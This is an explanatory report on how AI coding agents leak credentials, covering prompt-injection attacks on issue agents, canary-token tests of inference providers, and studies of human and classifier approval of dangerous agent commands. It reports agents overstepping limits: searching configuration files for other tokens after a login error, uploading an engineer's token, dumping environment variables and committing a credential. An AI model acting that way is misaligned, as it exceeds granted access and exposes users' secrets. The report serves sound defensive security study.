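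Tokens with fewer permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack. Microsoft recommends giving each token only the permissions its workflow needs, using a separate key for each workflow, and watching for unusual use. At Cline, though, the issue agent's GitHub token already had narrow permissions, and the danger came from the shared cache. Khan recommends that jobs with publishing tokens use no cache, and that projects publish nightly versions under a separate name with tokens that cannot change the production package. Cline removed the cache from its publishing workflows.

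Khan would also take away an issue agent's ability to run shell commands or write files, which would have prevented the first step he reproduced. It would not have stopped every leak described here, because Microsoft got the Anthropic key through a tool that only reads files, and an agent that can comment on an issue can publish whatever it has read.

The strongest remedy is to keep secrets away from any agent that reads outside text. Microsoft recommends Meta's Rule of Two for this purpose, and OpenAI applies part of the same idea by splitting its Codex workflow into isolated jobs. For an agent that labels issues, one job could read the issue and propose a label without a repository token. A second job, running an ordinary program, would check the proposal against a fixed list of labels and apply it. An attacker who controlled the first job could then cause a wrong label but could not change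 the repository. The first job would still need a key for its model, unless a program outside the agent's reach added the key to each request.

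## Leaks without an attacker

Every credential leak described so far began with an attacker or a researcher playing one. Agents also expose secrets while doing tasks their users gave them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes two examples involving credentials from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

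### From a login error to another token

Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but it takes initiative the user would not have approved.

An agent can end up using the wrong token through steps that each look sensible. When a login fails, an engineer would check whether the token was set and then open the configuration file to look for a misspelt name. The file may hold a second token, and trying it is the quickest way to finish the job. At some point the agent stops diagnosing the failure of its own token and starts looking for a replacement, but the commands for both are almost the same. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to detect.

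The harm depends on what the other token is for. A developer might have one token that can only read a database and another that can change it, and give the agent the first to keep it from making changes. If the agent switches to the second, it can change the database anyway, because the token is valid.

Anthropic does not explain why the agent uploaded the GitHub token. A job on the cluster may have needed it to download private code. The token stayed inside the company, but the agent had copied it to machines where the engineer had not put it and where other staff might have been able to read it. Egress control could easily have allowed the upload, since a company's list of trusted addresses would normally include its own cluster.

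Unlike the employee in the February exercise, a person reviewing these actions has not been told a false story, but they may still see very little. Since Claude Code can search files without approval, the first approval prompt might appear only when the agent uses the token it found. If that command refers to the token by a variable name, the user may not realise that the token belongs to another task. Auto mode, which replaces the reviewer with a classifier, is meant to block this kind of search.

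### Passwords exposed during a code review

In November 2026, TechRadar reported a similar case in *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026). When a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant later reported that it had exposed production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

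The assistant needed one file but also read everything around it. This kind of overreading is easy because a command that lists every environment variable is no harder to write than one that prints a single value. Repetition made the problem worse, and Udinmwen blames agents' lack of institutional memory, meaning that they don't carry past warnings forward. Correcting an agent in one session changes only that session's context, unless the user also saves the correction as an instruction or, better, makes it an enforced rule.

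The story appears to come from NordLayer, since TechRadar tags it with the company's name and its product AI Scout. As a security vendor, NordLayer benefits commercially when companies worry about their employees' agents. The assistant's confession is also weak evidence by itself, because a language model can give a convincing account of things it did not do. A log of the commands it ran would be much stronger evidence. Still, the behaviour closely resembles the credential search that Anthropic recorded among its own staff, and Anthropic had less to gain from reporting it.

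### Approvals that saved the secret

Sometimes the permission system stores the secret. Claude Code saves allow rules in a settings file, and if the user approved a command containing a password or token, the saved rule can include a plain-text copy of it. A developer who publishes the whole project folder then publishes the secret too.

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such local settings files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in shared settings files, saved transcripts of agent sessions and the projects' git history. Git keeps earlier versions of files, so deleting a settings file does not remove its secrets from the repository. Apiiro sells security for software built with agents, so it too profits from concern about such leaks.

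Nobody attacked these developers or their agents, and the permission prompt worked as designed. A person saw the command and approved it. But a user who was asked whether to run the command could easily overlook that approving it would also write it to disk.

### Where a secret goes once an agent has read it

The harness usually runs on the user's computer, but the model usually runs on its provider's servers, so whatever enters the context goes to the provider. If the agent opens a file containing a password, the password therefore leaves the machine before the agent tries to send anything. The harness normally sends the password again with each later request in the session, unless it has cut or summarised that part of the conversation. Only a model running on the user's own hardware avoids this.

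Sending a secret to the provider is not necessarily exfiltration, because the user or their employer has agreed to send the provider some data. But a company that agreed to send its source code may not have meant to include the password to its production database. The risk also depends on how many other companies handle the request. Some customers buy access through a router, a service that offers one interface to many inference providers (the companies that run the models) and passes requests on to them. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a request may pass through several routers before it reaches a model, and that each company on the way can see the whole prompt and the response.

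Customers can often ask for Zero Data Retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The setting covers only storage, so it doesn't stop anyone from reading a prompt as it passes through. A company further along the route may also not honour it.

### Two million planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of what happens to secrets in prompts. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. His team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The planted items included AWS keys, remote-login passwords, web links and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal,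 2026). Each item went into one prompt, which was sent once to one provider.

The most serious result was evidence that attackers had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the fullest account. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, each from a single request, and stole every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. If so, a customer's retention setting could not have prevented the theft.

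The attackers tested some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more secrets, tried to create their own users to keep their access, and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS in all. They gained nothing because the accounts were empty. The owner of a real production key would have had very little time to notice the leak and replace the key.

Other secrets surfaced without a break-in, as KBY Technologies and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, describe.

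| Kind of service | What happened to the planted secrets | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Three hosting providers | Attackers tried to use stolen AWS keys | Intruders had copied customers' prompts |
| Sellers on an open marketplace, where the cheapest offer gets the request | People opened the links and typed in the passwords by hand | Someone with access to the sellers' logs was reading prompts |
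| A Chinese AI lab | Its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention | The lab processed links from prompts whatever the privacy setting |
| A large US provider | It opened a link more than two months after a single request to its search service | The provider, or a system it used, had kept the link |

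In the Chinese lab's case, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. McDaniel writes that no person seemed to be involved when the secrets were tested. That is consistent with the rapid use of the AWS keys, but KBY Technologies reports that a person in France used a home connection to type in passwords from two prompts.

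### What a used secret proves

Each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it showed that someone or something had read that prompt. An attempted login with a planted AWS key is strong evidence of theft, because no legitimate system had a reason to use it. An opened link is weaker evidence, because a provider's software might open links automatically, for example to fetch a page the user seems to be asking about. However, this would not explain a visit weeks later.

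Seeing a secret used does not always show which company lost it, since several may have handled the same request. Dragos therefore mapped the routes its requests took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, and the error messages revealed the companies further along the route. KBY Technologies reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way and that several hundred included a system it could not identify.

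A secret can leak without being used, because an intruder may copy a prompt and never try the key in it, and an employee may read a stored prompt without opening the link. Three breaches is therefore a minimum for the services tested. The results also do not show how likely an ordinary customer's secret is to leak, because the researchers chose where to send the prompts and the largest theft happened in a few short periods.

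Dragos has not named the services in the study, so its findings neither implicate nor clear the largest providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose agents feature in most of the cases above. The large US provider in the table kept a link for a long time, but that does not show that an intruder took it. Cornelißen's recommendations from the study include buying directly from the company that makes the model, which at least avoids the routers and marketplaces.

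### What the providers have admitted

OpenRouter, a widely used router, announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models, from its Zero Data Retention list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of these steps were only precautions, and OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December. They may not be the three that Dragos found.

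Cornelißen reports that three companies have publicly confirmed incidents. Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server running without its full protections and could read requests during processing. At Novita, a routing error sent some customers' requests to another company's service, with no attacker involved.

The third company, Together AI, traced its leak to a coding agent. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, writes that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts in June and July for testing and stored them in a private repository. While working on a public project, the agent committed a credential that gave access to the private repository. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security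 researchers had planted, and then tested secrets found in them.

The agent leaked one of its company's credentials, and the outsider used it to reach secrets that customers had sent in their prompts. Customers would have lost those secrets even if they had refused every suspicious upload on their own machines, because Together AI already had copies. The company has since made Zero Data Retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

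### Asking before sending but not before reading

Many permission rules let an agent read freely and require approval only when it tries to change or send something. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, built-in tools for reading and searching files run without review because they cannot modify anything. This protects the files from damage but does not prevent disclosure. If an agent reads a file that contains a password, the model provider has normally received the password before the user is asked to approve an upload. Denying the upload keeps the password from another recipient but does not remove the copy the provider already has.

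Requiring approval for every read would be a poor remedy, because an agent may open dozens of files in an ordinary task and users of Claude Code already approved nearly every prompt they saw. A rule that denies access to the folders where tools keep their keys requires no decision from the user during the task. But it covers only the places someone thought to list, and a password may also turn up in an environment variable or an error log.

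A program could instead check text for secrets before the harness sends it to the model. McDaniel recommends this, and his employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool for it. Such scanners can miss secrets, as GitHub's did in Microsoft's test. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, as Claude Cowork does, is more dependable because it doesn't rely on recognising a secret in time. If an agent has already read a live password, it is safest for the owner to replace it, even if every later request to send it was refused.

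## Browser warnings and the study of repeated prompts

A permission prompt can stop a leak only if the person reads it, understands it and decides the risk justifies interrupting the task. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied how people respond to such interruptions, mostly in web browsers and on phones. They found that people usually ignore some warnings and usually obey others.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

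*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox went on to a site after the browser warned them about it. The study covered 25,405,944 warnings that users could override, recorded between late April and early July 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share their browser statistics.

There were three kinds of warnings. Browsers show a malware warning when a site is on a list of sites that spread malicious software, and they show a phishing warning when it is on a list of sites that try to trick visitors. A connection-security warning (or SSL warning, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic) means the browser cannot confirm it has reached the real site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let a certificate expire.

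| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection security | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. The exception, the 70.2%, supports the belief that people ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt think earlier laboratory studies made users look more careless than they are. In one of those studies, 46% of the participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

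Continuing past a warning is not always a mistake. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the rates at which users continued past them are close to miss rates, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through. Many connection warnings are false alarms that the browser usually can't distinguish from real attacks, so the 70.2% rate for those warnings does not mean that seven in ten attacks succeeded.

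The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters, but Akhawe and Felt could not isolate its effect. Chrome did not let users override connection warnings on some important sites, including Google and PayPal. If Chrome users would always have turned back from those sites, this rule could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so it warned only once about a site that a user chose to visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times would click through 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

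Firefox required three clicks to get past a connection warning, while Chrome required one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks had much effect on whether users overrode the warning, because users overrode Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though Chrome's took more clicks.

*Alice in Warningland* also reports signs of fatigue. Of the Chrome users who continued past a connection warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, made up 56% of Chrome's connection warnings. Users continued past it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and decided faster. They may have stopped reading a familiar warning, or they may have learned that this error was usually harmless on the sites they visited, and timing alone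 is not enough to tell which.

Technical skill did not reliably protect users. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra defence against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and Akhawe and Felt did not check whether Linux users were more skilled. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the assumption behind Claude Code's original prompts, that developers could read a command and judge the risk.

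### What a redesign of Chrome's warning achieved

Google then tested the effect of design by showing different warnings to different Chrome users. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) describes a trial of six versions that covered 130,754 warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) attributes a third to a half of the difference between the browsers to design. When Chrome briefly used a version of Firefox's warning, the share of users who turned back rose to 44%.

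Felt and her colleagues then wrote a new warning. They replaced the technical wording with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". To separate the effects of wording and layout, they also tested the new text in the old layout.

With the original warning, users turned back 30.9% of the time. The new text alone raised this only to 32.1%, but the new text and layout together raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The increase therefore seems unlikely to be due to novelty, although most users saw no more than one such warning a month and had little chance to get used to it.

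The new warning helped much less with understanding. In an online survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Respondents chose between a hacker reading the email, which was correct, and the computer getting malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% with the old Chrome text, but about 50% would have been correct by guessing.

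This success would be hard to repeat with an agent's permission prompts. A browser can steer everyone towards turning back because doing so is safe and usually causes little inconvenience. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so a layout that steered users towards "no" would also raise the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks. Users have to understand the requests to refuse the dangerous ones and allow the rest, and the redesign did little to improve understanding.

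### How attention fades with repetition

Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. In the theory that most warning researchers use, the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares new things with that model. Attention drops when they match closely and returns when they don't. This happens automatically and saves effort, since most familiar things need no response.

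In a brain imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice. They also found that people habituated less to polymorphic warnings, which look different each time.

That work covered single sessions, so it could not show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling.

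Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined across the week. The average number of times a participant's gaze settled on a point in an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The changing warnings held attention better throughout the week.

Vance and his colleagues conclude that habituation is an automatic response rather than wilful carelessness. The scans support an automatic component, but rating pictures of warnings in a scanner is very different from deciding whether to continue with a task. The scans therefore cannot show how much of people's everyday disregard for warnings comes from habituation.

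*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) includes a field experiment that came closer to everyday decisions. Students used their own phones to install and rank three apps from an online store each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app supposedly requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or recording audio at any time. Every student had passed a quiz on these four permissions.

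The researchers analysed data from 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission warnings, 2,695 of them for apps they should have refused. At the start, the students refused 87% of these risky apps. That rate fell over three weeks, but changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline considerably. Students whose warnings changed refused 76% at the end, compared with 55% for those whose warnings always looked the same.

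Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these decisions. In their model, the odds that a typical student with the unchanging warning would refuse a risky app started at about 8 to 1 and fell by roughly 2.7% with each warning. By the 71st warning, the average total per student, the odds were only slightly better than even. With the changing warning, the odds fell by about 1.2% each time. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of refusing the next risky app, but the gain did not last.

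The students knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance does not explain the decline. It may be due to inattention, but the students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a seemingly risky app. The researchers had made up the risky requests and checked that the apps were safe, so the harm suggested by the warnings never occurred.

In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, only 14% of people immediately noticed when the contents of a message changed after they had seen it repeatedly in quick succession. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who have habituated to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can tell the two apart. Giving security warnings a different look, or requiring a different kind of response to them, reduced this effect. An agent's harness often shows every request in the same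 box, so users who get used to harmless requests may also ignore dangerous ones.

### Consent dialogs and phone permissions

Habits can also carry over from one program to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied three features of the request, producing 12 versions. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, as did buttons that presented the decision as voluntary.

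Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to the licence agreements that people must accept before using most software. The more the request looked like a licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long users took to respond and whether they opened the online help.

In a classroom experiment reported in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found that people who saw a default button on a cookie notice agreed to more uses of their data. They also remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. A permission prompt with "yes" already selected could well encourage the same kind of consent.

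Phone permissions are closer to an agent's requests because they concern what a program may do. In 2012, Android showed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched others install an app in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess while watching them, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten did not know they existed. Three of the ten who knew but did not look said they used to.

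People who looked at permissions often did not understand them. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (2.6%) correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. On average, those who said they had looked at permissions got 30.3% of the answers right, compared with 18.6% for the rest.

Android displayed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". About a third of people (35.3%) knew it let an app place calls, but almost as many (31.8%) thought it let the app charge their credit card. People who made this mistake had apparently understood the heading but not the permission. An agent's short description of a command could mislead in the same way, because it may be easier to understand than the command but less complete.

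A fifth of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The researchers suggest that such people could warn others through app reviews. Such warnings would not work for most agent requests, which arise during one person's task and need an immediate answer.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Even people who are looking for danger miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

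The effect can be much stronger for rarer targets. In a game about finding illegal items, players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% for items that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which analysed the game, found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so it fell by about the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

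Part of the problem is haste. People who rarely find a target get used to answering "nothing here", and sometimes do so just before they notice one. They catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. An agent's user often can't correct a mistaken approval, because the agent may send the credential within moments.

Adding known targets to the search and telling people whether they found them can also reduce misses, but mostly for the kinds of target added. A company could similarly insert fake dangerous requests among real ones. If the fake requests were all uploads of key files, staff might get better at noticing those uploads but not at noticing a key hidden in an error log.

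The miss rates from these experiments do not apply directly to permission prompts, because searchers scanned a picture for an object, whereas an agent's user has to read a command and work out what it would do. The experiments still suggest that a reviewer who performs well on a test with many dangerous requests may do much worse at work, where such requests are rare.

### Three causes of a bad approval

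A person may approve a dangerous request because they did not look at it, did not understand it, or decided that checking was not worth the effort. Each case is recorded as the same click on "yes", but the remedies differ. Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different when the risk is higher, could help people who have stopped looking. People who do not understand the request need better information or a different reviewer, and a more noticeable prompt would do little for them.

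The third cause may not be a failure. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are rational to reject security advice. The advice protects them from the direct harm of an attack, but following it takes daily effort, which can be a far greater burden than the harm it would prevent.

For permission prompts, the argument depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 would leak a credential, and reading each request properly takes ten seconds. A user would then spend nearly 28 hours reading for each dangerous request. If careful reading caught half of them, preventing each leak would take about 56 hours. That could be worthwhile to protect the key to a company's production database, but not the password to an empty test account.

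The person who reads the prompts may also not be the one harmed by a leak. An employee who reads every prompt finishes less work, while the company or its customers bear most of the loss if a key gets out. The employee can therefore sensibly approve quickly even when the company would be better off if they read carefully. Training would not remove that conflict, but fewer unnecessary prompts would reduce it.

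Herley's argument is weaker when warnings are accurate and take little effort to read. Browser malware warnings are nearly always right, and most users heed them. The argument also depends on people having a reasonable idea of the risk. Someone who has approved thousands of requests without trouble may have learned that leaks are rare, but not how much harm one would do.

### How an agent's requests differ from a browser's warnings

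Agents can prompt users much more often than browsers or app stores do. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, and the students in the app-store experiment saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls in one job. If even a small fraction of them need approval, its user could see more prompts in an afternoon than those students saw in a week. The students' refusals fell substantially within three weeks, so approval fatigue, the decline in attention to permission prompts as their number grows, could set in faster with an agent.

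Agents' requests also vary more than browser warnings. A browser has a few standard warnings, and the safe response to all of them is to leave the site. An agent may ask to install a package, delete a folder or contact a server, often in a box that looks the same each time. The risk may depend on a single file name or address inside a long command. Changing the colour of the box could restore some attention, but it would not show the user which part of the command to examine.

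Permission requests are also harder to judge than browser warnings. A browser shows a malware warning because it already has evidence against the site. A permission prompt often appears only because that type of action needs approval, so the user has to look for evidence of danger that the prompt may not show. A browser user can stay safe by following the warning's recommendation, but many permission prompts don't recommend anything.

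This also affects how to interpret the finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. If nearly all the requests were harmless, careful reviewers would have approved at least as many. The approval rate therefore cannot show whether people noticed the dangerous requests. To measure that, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, as they do in experiments that plant dangerous requests among an agent's ordinary actions.

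## Do people notice a dangerous request? Two experiments

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's reports in the spring of 2026. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of the proposals in which Claude explains how it intends to do a task and asks for approval.

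Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click "yes" by reflex. They may, but the rate is poor evidence of it. The August announcement also describes an experiment that tested this directly by showing people a dangerous request and recording their answers.

### What an approval rate can show

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that request, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approved everything without reading it would stop no dangerous requests, yet their approval rate would be only a tenth of a percentage point higher, at 100%.

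A lower approval rate is no more informative. At 97%, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the refused requests are harmless, perhaps refused because the user wanted the work done another way. The rate is the same whether the dangerous request is among the 30 refused or the 970 approved.

Anthropic does not explain the rise from 93% to 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. Auto mode's classifier had also been available as an alternative since March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

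The comparison with plans shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan describes a whole task before work starts, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. Even users who read every command carefully would have little reason to refuse 39% of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when needed pay less attention to approval requests. This may work for a bad edit, which the developer can undo, but once the agent has sent a credential, an interruption is likely to be too late. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time, and fatigue.

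### Actions that never produce a prompt

The approval rate doesn't count actions the agent takes without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also read files and contact servers. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent a way to do almost anything without asking. If they are only of users with a rule, about a quarter of all users had done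 so.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off, so even an attentive user had no requests to refuse. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts does less harm.

Smaller studies suggest why people do this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits before its main experiment. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions run automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information,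 such as a request to run a setup script that didn't show the script's code.

### One dangerous command per session

For the August experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

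Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The margin of error for the human result is about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also counted 800 commands that the classifier blocked but the tester approved, and six that the tester blocked but the classifier allowed. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the number of commands that both blocked and the number that both allowed.

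| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

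If each command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the two would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes they will cover each other's mistakes. A person might add more if the classifier handled routine requests and passed on only the doubtful ones, but the experiment does not show how well that would work, because the testers had to answer every prompt in the session.

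### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The testers' decline fits the earlier research on habituation, but it happened within a single session.

Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, however, because testers blocked only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Showing fewer prompts might keep people at that rate, but this would still be a very weak safeguard. Some testers may also have arrived with habits formed by prompts in their own work, which shorter sessions would not remove.

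The decline could also have another explanation. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, or how many testers saw it late.

Each tester judged only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one person in seven is reliably careful, or that nearly everyone is careful about one time in seven. A company could look for reliably careful people to be its reviewers only if the first explanation is right.

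### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company designed the comparison and had an interest in the result. It has not published the commands or broken down the results by type, so we cannot tell how many of them would have exposed a credential.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably helped the classifier. Auto mode checks whether a command matches what the user asked for, and one inserted from outside is unlikely to. Auto mode did far worse on a harder set of tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), where it blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often it catches dangerous actions in general.

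The testers were not protecting their own projects or keys, and people with nothing to lose may approve requests more freely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown. A tester who refused every prompt would have counted as catching the dangerous command. In Anthropic's usage data, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, their false alarm rate cannot be much higher than 3%. But these users are different people from the testers, in a different setting. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study better suited to measuring false alarms, in which 80 volunteers judged both unsafe and legitimate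 requests.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts the finding about people and agrees that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he has doubts about auto mode as a replacement, pointing out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results that Anthropic published alongside the experiment.

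### A game in which players knew to look

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) analyses independent data from a browser game, covering more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, though it is not an academic study. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some were threats. On average they caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

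| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored keys | 35.0% |

Players missed attempts to read or send out secrets about three times as often as they missed obviously destructive commands. A command to delete everything looks alarming by itself, but players need to know what a configuration file contains to see the danger in opening it.

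The threat that players missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a command that ran one of the project's own scripts. The script's name suggested a routine analysis, but the script also sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but many players apparently did not read them or did not connect them with the command. Players missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran untrusted code.

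Players in the game also blocked safe commands. They blocked a harmless switch to a company's internal package server 59% of the time and the routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Blocking a fifth of safe requests would still be unworkable in a job where one request in 1,000 is dangerous, because the reviewer would refuse about 200 safe requests for each real threat.

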